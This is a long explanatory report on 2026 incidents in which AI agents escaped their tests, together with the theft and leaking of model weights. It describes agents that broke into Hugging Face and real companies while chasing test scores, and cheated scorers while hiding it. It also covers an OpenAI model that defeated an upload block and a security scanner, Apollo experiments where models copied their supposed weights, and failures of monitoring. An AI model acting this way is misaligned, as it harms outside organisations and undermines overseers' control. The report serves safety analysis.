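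| OpenAI research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | ExploitGym | Break-in at Hugging Face; misuse of accounts on other services | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI disclosed its role ten days after the break-in began |
| Anthropic internal test model | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company | Break-in at one real company | Anthropic found it in old records on July 23–24 and published on July 30 |
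| OpenAI research model (September) | A training run | Contact with a public chatbot | OpenAI contained it; public by late September |
| Alibaba-linked agent (reported March) | Training tasks | None known | Firewall alerts; the team described it in a paper |
| Early Claude Mythos Preview (reported April) | Leave a test computer and message a researcher | Unrequested posts on public websites | The researcher received the email; Anthropic described it in the model's safety report |
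| *Released models under test* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company | Copied credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data | Same review by Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems | Same review by Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at the UK AI Security Institute | Find a way into a simulated network | Used another lab's exposed access token; opened accounts with outside services | The institute found it in its test runs |

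The distinction between the groups is unclear in two places. Anthropic doesn't date each of its three incidents, so Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 may not have been released at the time of its test. In the British case, OpenAI explains that the agents were allowed to use the internet but had no clear rules about how. The institute considers this a possible cause.

None of this evidence gives a reliable rate of misbehavior. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic was looking for one kind of incident in one kind of test. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehavior by large developers' agents, including faked results and escapes from tests, but that list doesn't include the total number of runs. Even if the rate is tiny, a developer that launches tens of thousands of agents in a week will see rare behavior regularly.

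### Were the tests simply misconfigured?

Anthropic regards its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and the evidence largely supports this view. The models had been given a false statement, and they used an open connection instead of breaking through a barrier. If somebody had checked the connection before the test, none of the three break-ins would have happened.

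But the models behaved differently from one another once they had evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized this in all four of its runs and continued each time. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The internal model stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison, and the improvement from the oldest model to the newest could easily be luck. Still, the same set-up mistake led to a longer attack with one model than with another, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation.

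Misconfiguration explains less of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had repaired the server and removed the flaws it knew about, but within a day of the restart, agents had found others that nobody, including the server's makers, had known about. If every undiscovered flaw counted as a misconfiguration, the word would cover any successful break-in.

OpenAI's later experience suggests that there are more such flaws to find. During the pause after the September incident, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found more previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

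### How much did the missing safeguards matter?

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In some of its experiments, the tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

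Both companies have an interest in this finding, because it implies that their products are safe, and OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary. A hundredfold drop also would not necessarily have prevented the attack. If there had been seven attackers instead of 700, they might have given up for lack of help, or one of them might still have found the exposed credentials, as a single agent did in July.

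The companies had a good reason to leave the filters off, because they needed to see what the raw model could do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since a monitor can watch a model and page somebody when it leaves the test without affecting its score. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It had improved those monitors using this incident, so the claim somewhat overstates how well they work. Even a worse monitor would have had plenty of evidence, because hundreds of agents were discussing their plans in writing.

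Someone also has to act on an alert. The tool worked on June 27, but the staff who answered its alarm let the run continue.

### Was the model just doing its task?

Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR agree that the agents did not aim to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. OpenAI stresses that the agents were trying to look up solutions. METR found that many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, and thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how to fool the scorer. On both accounts, the agents' goal was a passing score. Greenblatt adds that they tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

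The tasks that came up on the message board during the attack support this explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Part of the gap may arise because an agent that can't finish keeps running and has longer to stumble on the board, but that is still consistent with an agent that won't give up.

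The agents were instructed to use one particular flaw in one particular program, so it is too generous to say they were just doing their task. Attacking a company was not even an overeager attempt at that task, and several agents wrote as much. By then, some had dropped their own task to collect things that might be useful to the group.

OpenAI traced part of this behavior to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score. Reinforcement learning then made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that this sort of probing grew more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply. The model had also trained during the weeks in May and June when agents were using the improvised message board. Rebuilding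 the server couldn't remove the behavior, because the model had already learned it from a flawed training environment.

The research model's 95% share suggests, but does not establish, that this made it worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same tasks and also ran without filters. OpenAI has not published how many agents of each model it launched. If 95% of them ran on the research model, the two models were equally prone to join.

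### Are the disclosures a form of advertising?

A company that admits its model broke into a well-defended business is also telling customers and investors how capable the model is. It is reasonable to suspect that such admissions are partly promotional, and some of the wording adds to that suspicion. OpenAI's first statement described the unnamed model as "even more capable" than its best-known one. Anthropic ends its account by listing ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its newest model stopped.

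Advertising does not explain the events themselves. Hugging Face announced the attack before it knew who was behind it. When OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. OpenAI was admitting to a break-in that Hugging Face had reported to law enforcement, and Fortune noted in its reporting on Delangue that the developer could be liable for what such agents do.

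The German wiki incident is also evidence against the theory. The agents' activity there ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers who studied it inferred that the company had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently told nobody, although it would have had reason to announce the incident if it regarded such incidents as good publicity. It seems more likely that the company discloses what others are likely to find and presents it as favorably as it can.

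OpenAI's control over the outside investigation also fits that pattern. The company limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which left out the origins of the behavior in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the question of whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where its report notes otherwise. METR praised OpenAI's openness and stands by its own findings, but acknowledged that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

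Shortly before this investigation, METR had argued that outside experts should be able to run the models involved in serious incidents. The best way to choose between these explanations would be to give the research model the same tasks with monitoring on, or only solvable tasks, and see whether it still looks for a way out. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model as a precaution. Running the experiment would require reactivating the dangerous prototype.

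## Can a trial model be stolen, leaked or misused before it is finished?

OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its research model because it still held the copies. If an outsider had taken one, encrypting the others would not have affected that copy. Weights can get out in several ways, and people can also do harm with a model whose weights never leave the company.

To steal a model, an outsider has to get into the developer's network or buildings, find the weights and move a very large file out before anyone stops the transfer. A leak is easier because the person responsible, perhaps an employee, a researcher or an early customer, already has permission to hold or use the weights. They need only a motive, which may be as mild as wanting to share something interesting. In self-exfiltration, the model copies its own weights, so it has to have access to them, connect to the outside and find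 other computers to run on. Misuse doesn't require a copy of the weights, because anyone who can send the model requests can ask it for help with something harmful.

### Why a later fix misses the copy

After a theft, leak or self-exfiltration, anyone who finds the model's weights outside the company can copy them again. A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes because it knows who bought them, and a software company can repair a program that checks for updates. Model weights, however, work without contacting the developer. If the developer retrains its own copy to refuse dangerous requests, the copy outside the company does not change.

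Filters, monitoring and access limits run on the developer's computers, so a stolen or leaked copy of a model lacks them. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that anyone with the weights can train the model further until its safety measures are gone. A stolen finished model could therefore end up almost as dangerous as a stolen trial model, even if it had passed every release test. A trial model's missing safeguards matter much more when someone misuses it on the company's own systems, where the finished version would have refused or a filter would have blocked the answer.

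If a trial model is stolen, its developer loses the chance to act fully on what it learns from testing. It may find that the model knows too much about pathogens and train the successor on text without that material, or it may decide never to release the model, but neither decision affects the thief's copy.

In some fields, a stolen model gets less dangerous with age. If it is good at finding software flaws, defenders with a newer model can find and fix many of the same flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, warns that biology is harder because it takes longer to build ways to detect and counter a threat.

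### How well do developers guard the weights?

The usual standard for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for which the American research organization RAND interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts. The report lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, but an attacker could also bribe an employee, get an accomplice hired or break in with guns. The report also describes five levels of security, each intended to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

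| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Commercial security products, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, a record of every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
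| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

RAND calls for more layers at the higher levels because it assumes that state attackers know of flaws nobody else has found, so any one barrier may fail. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently of the others, an attacker would get through two layers one time in a hundred and four layers one time in ten thousand. Real layers rarely fail independently, since the same stolen password may open several of them, so RAND also asks for the layers to be independent.

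The levels are only a rough guide. RAND's experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put leading developers at roughly level 3 on RAND's security scale. This is the author's judgment, and the companies tend to describe their protection in other terms. If it is right, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal the weights, but a determined intelligence agency might well succeed. The essay credits Anthropic with some measures closer to level 4. For example, the company limits how much data can leave its systems, although it does this in the network, while level 4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

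In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its security and safety goals, Anthropic says it hopes and expects that its models are highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers." According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the company's rules from early 2026 by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4. This recommendation does not show that Anthropic meets the standard itself.

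The *Roadmap* also indicates how hard the top levels are to reach. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October 19 it reported some progress. It had built prototype environments with extreme security practices and run its usual workloads in them to find out how much productivity it would lose. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had put less effort into physical security. The prototype environments were the harmless kind that Brooks had in mind, because if one proves unworkable, Anthropic can delete it and lose only some working time.

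### Few known thefts

On September 30, 2026, Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access the companies' model weights, and for details of the companies' defenses. Few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known, according to a French version of Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

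She distinguishes theft from a practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many times, in which Chinese companies train their own models on the answers of leading American ones. The resulting model imitates the original and may be much less capable. Training it requires access to the original's answers, so a model that nobody outside the company can use is fairly safe from this kind of copying.

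The short list of known thefts is not very reassuring, because victims can't be relied on to notice a theft that leaves the original file in place. RAND notes that most of the long-running intrusions typical of state hackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy agency that stole a model would also have good reason to keep its use secret.

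The lack of known cases is still some evidence against frequent theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom. It is only weak evidence against theft by governments. Khanna's letters might produce better evidence, because companies may know of attempts they have never made public, but each company can only report what it detected.

### Two leaks

In its 2024 report, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. It cited news reports of two cases, one involving a research model from Meta and the other an early model from the French company Mistral, and neither required a break-in.

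Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models for research, on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on an internet forum for anyone to download. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which was a large download in 2023 but one that enthusiasts could still manage.

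Meta asked websites to take copies down, but other copies kept spreading. Within days a programmer had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. A team at Stanford then trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600. The team worked openly and for legitimate purposes, but their method would have worked just as well for anybody with a leaked copy.

In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and this time published the weights itself. The chat versions had safety training, which the original LLaMA lacked, but anyone who preferred a model without it could keep using the original. The leak doesn't seem to have led to any severe harm, probably because LLaMA was not very capable by today's standards. It is good evidence of how quickly weights spread, but not of what would happen if a model that can break into well-defended systems leaked.

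The Mistral leak is closer to the theft of a prototype. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and its quality surprised people who tried it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had built it from Llama 2 in a hurry so that it could start working with a few selected customers and learn what they needed. It had already moved on to better models.

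The leaked file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognize its own model and perhaps trace which copy got out and who leaked it, but can't help it get the file back. Mensch took the leak lightly and suggested that the poster might credit Mistral. Within weeks, users had converted the model to other formats and merged it with other models, and Mistral had launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, without releasing its weights.

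Mensch could be relaxed because the worst likely outcome was some lost business. As Brooks would have advised, his company had tried an early version on a few willing customers and then built a better one. If Miqu had been dangerous, the same sensible procedure would have let one employee at another company make a dangerous model available to anyone who wanted it. A developer can avoid this risk by letting early customers use the model only on the developer's servers, as most leading companies now do. The remaining risks come from the developer's own staff and from the model itself.

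### Can a model copy itself out?

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a model copied its own weights to computers outside the developer's control. The evidence comes from tests of whether models are able to do this.

The UK AI Security Institute has published the best-known results on self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. The institute divides self-exfiltration and the steps that would follow it into smaller tasks, such as copying weights to another machine or obtaining money and computing power, and tests models on each task in a controlled setting. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute found that the success rate on these tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

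The institute cautions that these settings are simplified and that a model that succeeds in them might not succeed under real conditions. In a real attempt, the model would have to complete many steps in a row while people tried to stop it. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of five steps, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. That figure is only illustrative, because a model can retry a failed step and a vigilant security team might stop the model permanently after the first suspicious one.

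To run, a copy would also need to rent suitable computers, find someone willing to provide them or take over other people's. The first two options cost money and leave records, and the third may alert the owner. A copy that is only stored on a stolen account does nothing until someone runs it, but a person who found it could do so.

The institute's figures are also more than a year old, and the newest models are considerably more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Both incidents involved some of the skills a model would need for self-exfiltration, though neither was a case of it. They make the controlled tests look less artificial than they did in 2025.

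A model that could copy its own weights would not necessarily try. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in their task gave them a reason to copy their weights. In experiments that Apollo Research published in 2024, some models tried to copy what they took to be their weights after reading that the developer planned to replace the models. The weights were not real, and the researchers had written the scenario so that copying would serve the goal they had given the model. The experiments show that a model can think of copying its weights when its circumstances suggest it, but they do not measure how often a model would do so in ordinary work.

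A limit on outgoing data slows down a thief, a disloyal employee or a model copying itself, so it may not matter much to the security team which of them is doing the copying. The model differs from the other two mainly in that the company itself has put it on the network and given it work there.

### Misuse without a copy

An employee who wants to misuse a trial model can use one that won't refuse harmful requests. Companies keep such versions, known as helpful-only models, to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview in a trial of how much AI helps people with virology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists other internal models that could be dangerous if misused. Developers train some to behave badly so that researchers can study the behavior, and give others extra training on hazardous subjects to see how capable they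 could become.

Delaney and colleagues analyze the risk from insiders in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Means are what the model lets a person do that a public model would not. A motive could be ideology, money or pressure from a foreign government. Opportunity depends on who has access and whether anyone is watching. They recommend that companies report their protections against insiders to regulators confidentially, because insiders could use a public report to get around them.

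This secrecy makes the size of the problem hard to judge. There is no publicly known case of an employee using an unreleased model for a serious attack, but an outsider would be unlikely to hear of one. Stix and colleagues describe the privileged access that staff have to internal models and propose several tiers of access, based on need and possibly on security clearance. Their threat analysis covers loss of control and the concentration of power, and explicitly excludes misuse.

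The number of people with access to the weights is also uncertain. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published questions for AI companies, including how many people have privileged access to the weights, directly or indirectly, and how that number has changed. Some of RAND's experts had insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use a model without being able to copy it could partly satisfy both sides. It does not prevent misuse, because an employee can still ask the model for help with an attack.

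Companies often give people other than their employees access to trial models. Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that the company disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on these conversations, which averaged about 400,000 a day. If one in ten million had come from someone with bad intentions, there would have been 13 such conversations. The 133 million figure counts opportunities for misuse and is not evidence that anyone misused a model.

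Employees can also remove a safeguard by mistake. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same month, that it was building controls to prevent its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

### Unauthorized users of Mythos Preview

The clearest reported case of unauthorized access to a restricted model also came through a contractor. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized people had been using it too.

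Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays Bloomberg's account. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors had some access to Anthropic's services and used it to reach Mythos Preview, then let colleagues in. Information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, helped the group. They reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, and avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that the group got in on the day Anthropic launched the limited release.

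Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the report. A spokesperson told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that the company had found no breach beyond an outside vendor's systems and no sign that its own systems had been compromised. Bloomberg's source is therefore the main evidence for what the group did with the model.

If the account is right, nobody took the weights, so Anthropic could end the access as soon as it knew about it. It could not have done so if the weights had leaked, as LLaMA's did. But the harmless outcome depended on the group's restraint. Someone else with the same access could have asked the model how to break into a bank's systems, and closing the account afterwards would not have taken back the answer.

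The model was also past its earliest stage. Anthropic had been using a version internally since February 24, six weeks before it announced the limited release on April 7. By then it had decided that the model was too dangerous for general sale, but it failed to restrict access to its chosen users for even a day.

### A research model turned around

Authorized users can also discover that a model is more dangerous than they thought. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a small American drug-discovery company, described such a case in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. The researchers had used AI to design drugs for years and, by their own account, had hardly thought about misuse.

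One part of their system proposed new molecules, and the other predicted each molecule's properties and scored it. Normally the score rose if the molecule was likely to act on a disease and fell if it was likely to be poisonous, so over many rounds the system moved toward safe and useful drugs. For the conference, the researchers reversed the toxicity part of the score, so that predicted toxicity raised it.

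In less than six hours on an ordinary company server, the system generated 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that were not in its training data, and many were new molecules predicted to be more toxic.

The researchers made none of these substances, and the model could have been wrong about many of them. Anyone who wanted to produce one would also have needed chemical expertise, equipment and raw materials, some of which governments control. The experiment therefore measures how fast a model can suggest dangerous substances, and identifying a substance is only one of the obstacles a poisoner faces.

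This case complicates the view that small, specialized models are usually safe. The model could not write a sentence or use a browser, and it cost very little compared with a modern language model. It was dangerous because a model that can predict toxicity well enough to avoid it can also be used to seek it. No safeguard prevented that use, because the people using the model were the ones who would have designed the safeguards.

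Urbina and colleagues observed that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. Their experiment was a throwaway prototype, but this knowledge meant they could not fully discard it, even though nobody had copied a file.

### Do size and secrecy protect a trial model?

Trial models may be safer than this suggests. Their weights are very large, which makes them hard to move unnoticed, and few outsiders know what a company has on its servers.

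A trial model with few users is easier to protect from theft than a released one in one respect, because the company can cap its outgoing data more tightly. RAND expects the weights of leading models to take up terabytes and thinks this makes theft easier to detect and prevent. Suppose a trial model takes up two terabytes and 500 employees each receive a million tokens of text from it a day, at about four bytes per token. Together they receive two gigabytes a day. If the company capped outgoing data at that rate, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 1,000 days to extract the weights. A popular public model of the same size that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out four terabytes, twice its own size, so a cap that left room for its customers would hardly slow a thief down.

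The advantage shrinks when employees run agents. If each employee's agents produce 100 times as much text, the same calculation gives ten days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The limits also can't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so RAND combines them with guards, searches and control over who may enter.

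A model's size is less of an obstacle once the model has been stolen, because running it costs far less than training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens produced. At that price, a thief could produce more than 15 trillion tokens for what the training cost.

Secrecy helps protect a trial model because outsiders cannot train an imitation on answers they never see, and they may not know which server to attack. Delaney and colleagues argue that an internal model would probably be no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. That seems right for a single well-guarded copy. But a model in development tends to exist in many versions, and RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can undo otherwise thorough protection. After the July attack, OpenAI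 believed it had shut down the whole model family, but it took six days to find a checkpoint that was still running. METR has also pointed out that stored weights can be stolen even when nobody is using them.

Companies are also not very good at keeping secrets. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology. In March 2026 a badly configured website system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it. Know-how gets out even more easily than files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that someone can pass on some of the methods behind a model in a brief conversation. A rival or a government may learn from those methods which company has a model worth stealing, though it would not yet have the model itself.

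Secrecy protects least against people who already know about the model, and such people were involved in both the Mistral leak and the reported access to Mythos Preview. It may also become less effective over time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up their own research. The best model in the world might then stay inside one company for a long time, giving foreign governments more reason to try to steal it the longer it stayed there.

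## What happened when OpenAI withdrew and repaired an unreleased model?

In the spring of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model published a research result that it had instructions to keep inside the company. OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, worked on it, and later restored limited access. Brooks would have recognized this procedure of letting a few users try an early version, watching what goes wrong and fixing it before more people get the system. The main account is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026.

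### A model that kept trying

OpenAI designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. By July it was already famous for disproving a conjecture by Paul Erdős, a result OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, as a power of n whose exponent approaches 1. The model constructed arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that the fixed amount can be 0.014.

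The model was just as persistent when OpenAI had placed the obstacle deliberately. Earlier models stopped at the limits of their isolated environment and went back to the user, but this one often looked for a way to act outside it.

OpenAI's main example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Each step adjusts the model's weights once. In the relevant version of the contest, entrants may change only how the training program makes these adjustments. OpenAI's model found a better way to shrink them toward the end of training. In the simplest schedule, their size falls in a straight line, so halfway through this cooldown it is 50% of its starting value. OpenAI's model used a power law, in which the size is proportional to the remaining fraction of the cooldown raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 1.2, for example,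 the size is about 44% of its starting value at the halfway point.

OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. Its environment should have blocked the upload, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and posted the result.

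Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI's wording suggests that they had also looked for a way out and failed to find one. If so, they had the same inclination as this model, and it was harmless only because they weren't good enough at acting on it.

The conflicting instructions partly excuse the model. A new employee might also wonder which to follow, but would hardly spend an hour defeating the company's network controls instead of asking. Misunderstanding is less likely to explain a second episode, in which the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved and tried to get their private solutions from the scoring system. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model found a way around it and said, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing so.

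OpenAI describes the internal use as limited and monitored but does not give the number of users. The monitoring did not stop the upload. In the commentary *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi complains that the company never explains why its old system caught the incident only afterwards.

### The repair

OpenAI first paused internal use of the model. An employee who posts as roon thought it boded well for safety that the company would take down a well-loved system even though this hurt its own research. OpenAI gives no dates for the pause. The upload happened by about May 11, and the company had restored limited access several weeks before July 20, so the repair probably took less than two months.

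Staff then turned the failures they had seen, which the existing tests had missed, into new tests. OpenAI warns that tests meant for models that work for shorter periods can miss what a long-running model does. It reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behavior in real use, but gives no figures.

The repair also included more alignment training. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained this one to remember them better. thezvi doubts that forgetting was the real problem and thinks the model was putting its goal ahead of its instructions. The scanner episode supports this view, because the model announced that it was getting around a control, so it hadn't forgotten the control. But OpenAI mentions memory only as an example, so the training may have covered other things too.

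OpenAI also changed its monitoring to follow the whole session. Controls on AI assistants usually deal with one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. This works badly for an agent that may run for days, because a series of actions can be worrying even if each one is allowed. If the model seems to be getting around a limit, the new monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

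The monitor's effectiveness depends heavily on that user, who started the task and presumably wants it finished. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one session in 1,000 contains a serious breach, and that the monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 2% of the other sessions. In 100,000 sessions there would be 95 justified alerts and about 2,000 false ones. A user who clicked "continue" at every alert would be right about 95% of the time but would let through every breach the monitor had caught. OpenAI faces this problem in practice. It made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less, which it says it has done without weakening the safeguards.

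### What did the replay establish?

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

OpenAI does not say how many cases it replayed or what share the safeguards caught before and after the repair. The number matters because even with no serious misses in 20 independent cases, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI would need about 300 such cases to lower that limit to 1%.

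The replayed sessions also differed from the originals. OpenAI warns that the model won't necessarily try the same thing again, because its behavior is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. When it doesn't, the replay doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught the attempt. All the tasks in the set had also already gone wrong once, so the replay is weak evidence about faults nobody has seen yet.

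OpenAI gives three examples of what the safeguards missed. In one, the model started a second coding agent with permission checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. In another, after something it had been using disappeared, the model explored other machines assigned to its user and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. In the third, it ran a command to stop every program it could on a machine, but the command timed out.

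In the last two cases, something other than the monitor limited the damage. These incidents were minor if OpenAI rated severity by outcome, but they would look more serious if rated by what the model was trying to do, especially the attempt to enter other people's machines.

OpenAI had outsiders check the model's proof and later let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it reports no outside check of this repair. Its other evidence is that it has observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed, which thezvi takes to mean that it has probably observed less serious cases. OpenAI published this assurance a week after the Hugging Face attack ended and a day before it disclosed its own agents' part in it. It is unclear whether the models in the two cases were related, but this kind of assurance depends on how well the company can detect what its models do.

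### What OpenAI could not take back

OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but several contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cited it, the first reaching the target in 3,030 steps and the last in 2,890.

A competitor's model produced one of the six. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company, which develops AI models and tools, had two agents work on the contest for about two weeks. One used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and together they did about 10,000 training runs. Both agents could read the public submissions and relied on them, because the agents were good at combining and tuning known methods but struggled to come up with new ones.

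By May 14 Opus held the record at 2,930 steps, with an entry that credited the post from OpenAI's model. The final recipes of both agents list an exponent of 1.2 for the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudges, and their earlier recipes list no such setting. Opus beat a human record of 2,990 steps, and OpenAI's list of entries that cite the post includes one at that figure. So the leaked idea had probably gone into a human record and then a rival model's record before OpenAI announced the mathematical result on May 20.

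No harm came of this. The speedrun exists so that people can build on each other's work, and OpenAI lost at most a small trade secret. That secret may have had some value, though, since Muon, a training method that came out of the speedrun, has been useful in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

If OpenAI had asked the model to look for flaws in software that hospitals use, the same conflict between instructions might have led it to post a working attack on GitHub. OpenAI could have closed the post just as quickly, but anyone who had read it would still have had the attack. The pause, new tests, training and monitor would have made the model's next session safer, but they would not have protected the hospitals, which would have needed a fix from the software's maker and time to install it. If the model had posted a recipe for a dangerous substance instead, no such fix would have existed.

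In either case, the best chance to prevent the harm would have been during the hour before the upload. A monitor that follows the whole session could notice a model searching for a way out and pause it, provided the pause works. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring of a later OpenAI training run flagged a breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

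### A success for iterative deployment?

OpenAI presents the case as evidence for iterative deployment, which means giving access in stages and correcting the system based on what the developer learns at each stage. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer also needs limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The case supports much of this, because the earlier tests missed the fault and it appeared while only the company's own people had access to the model. If OpenAI had relied on those tests and released the model, customers might have discovered the fault instead.

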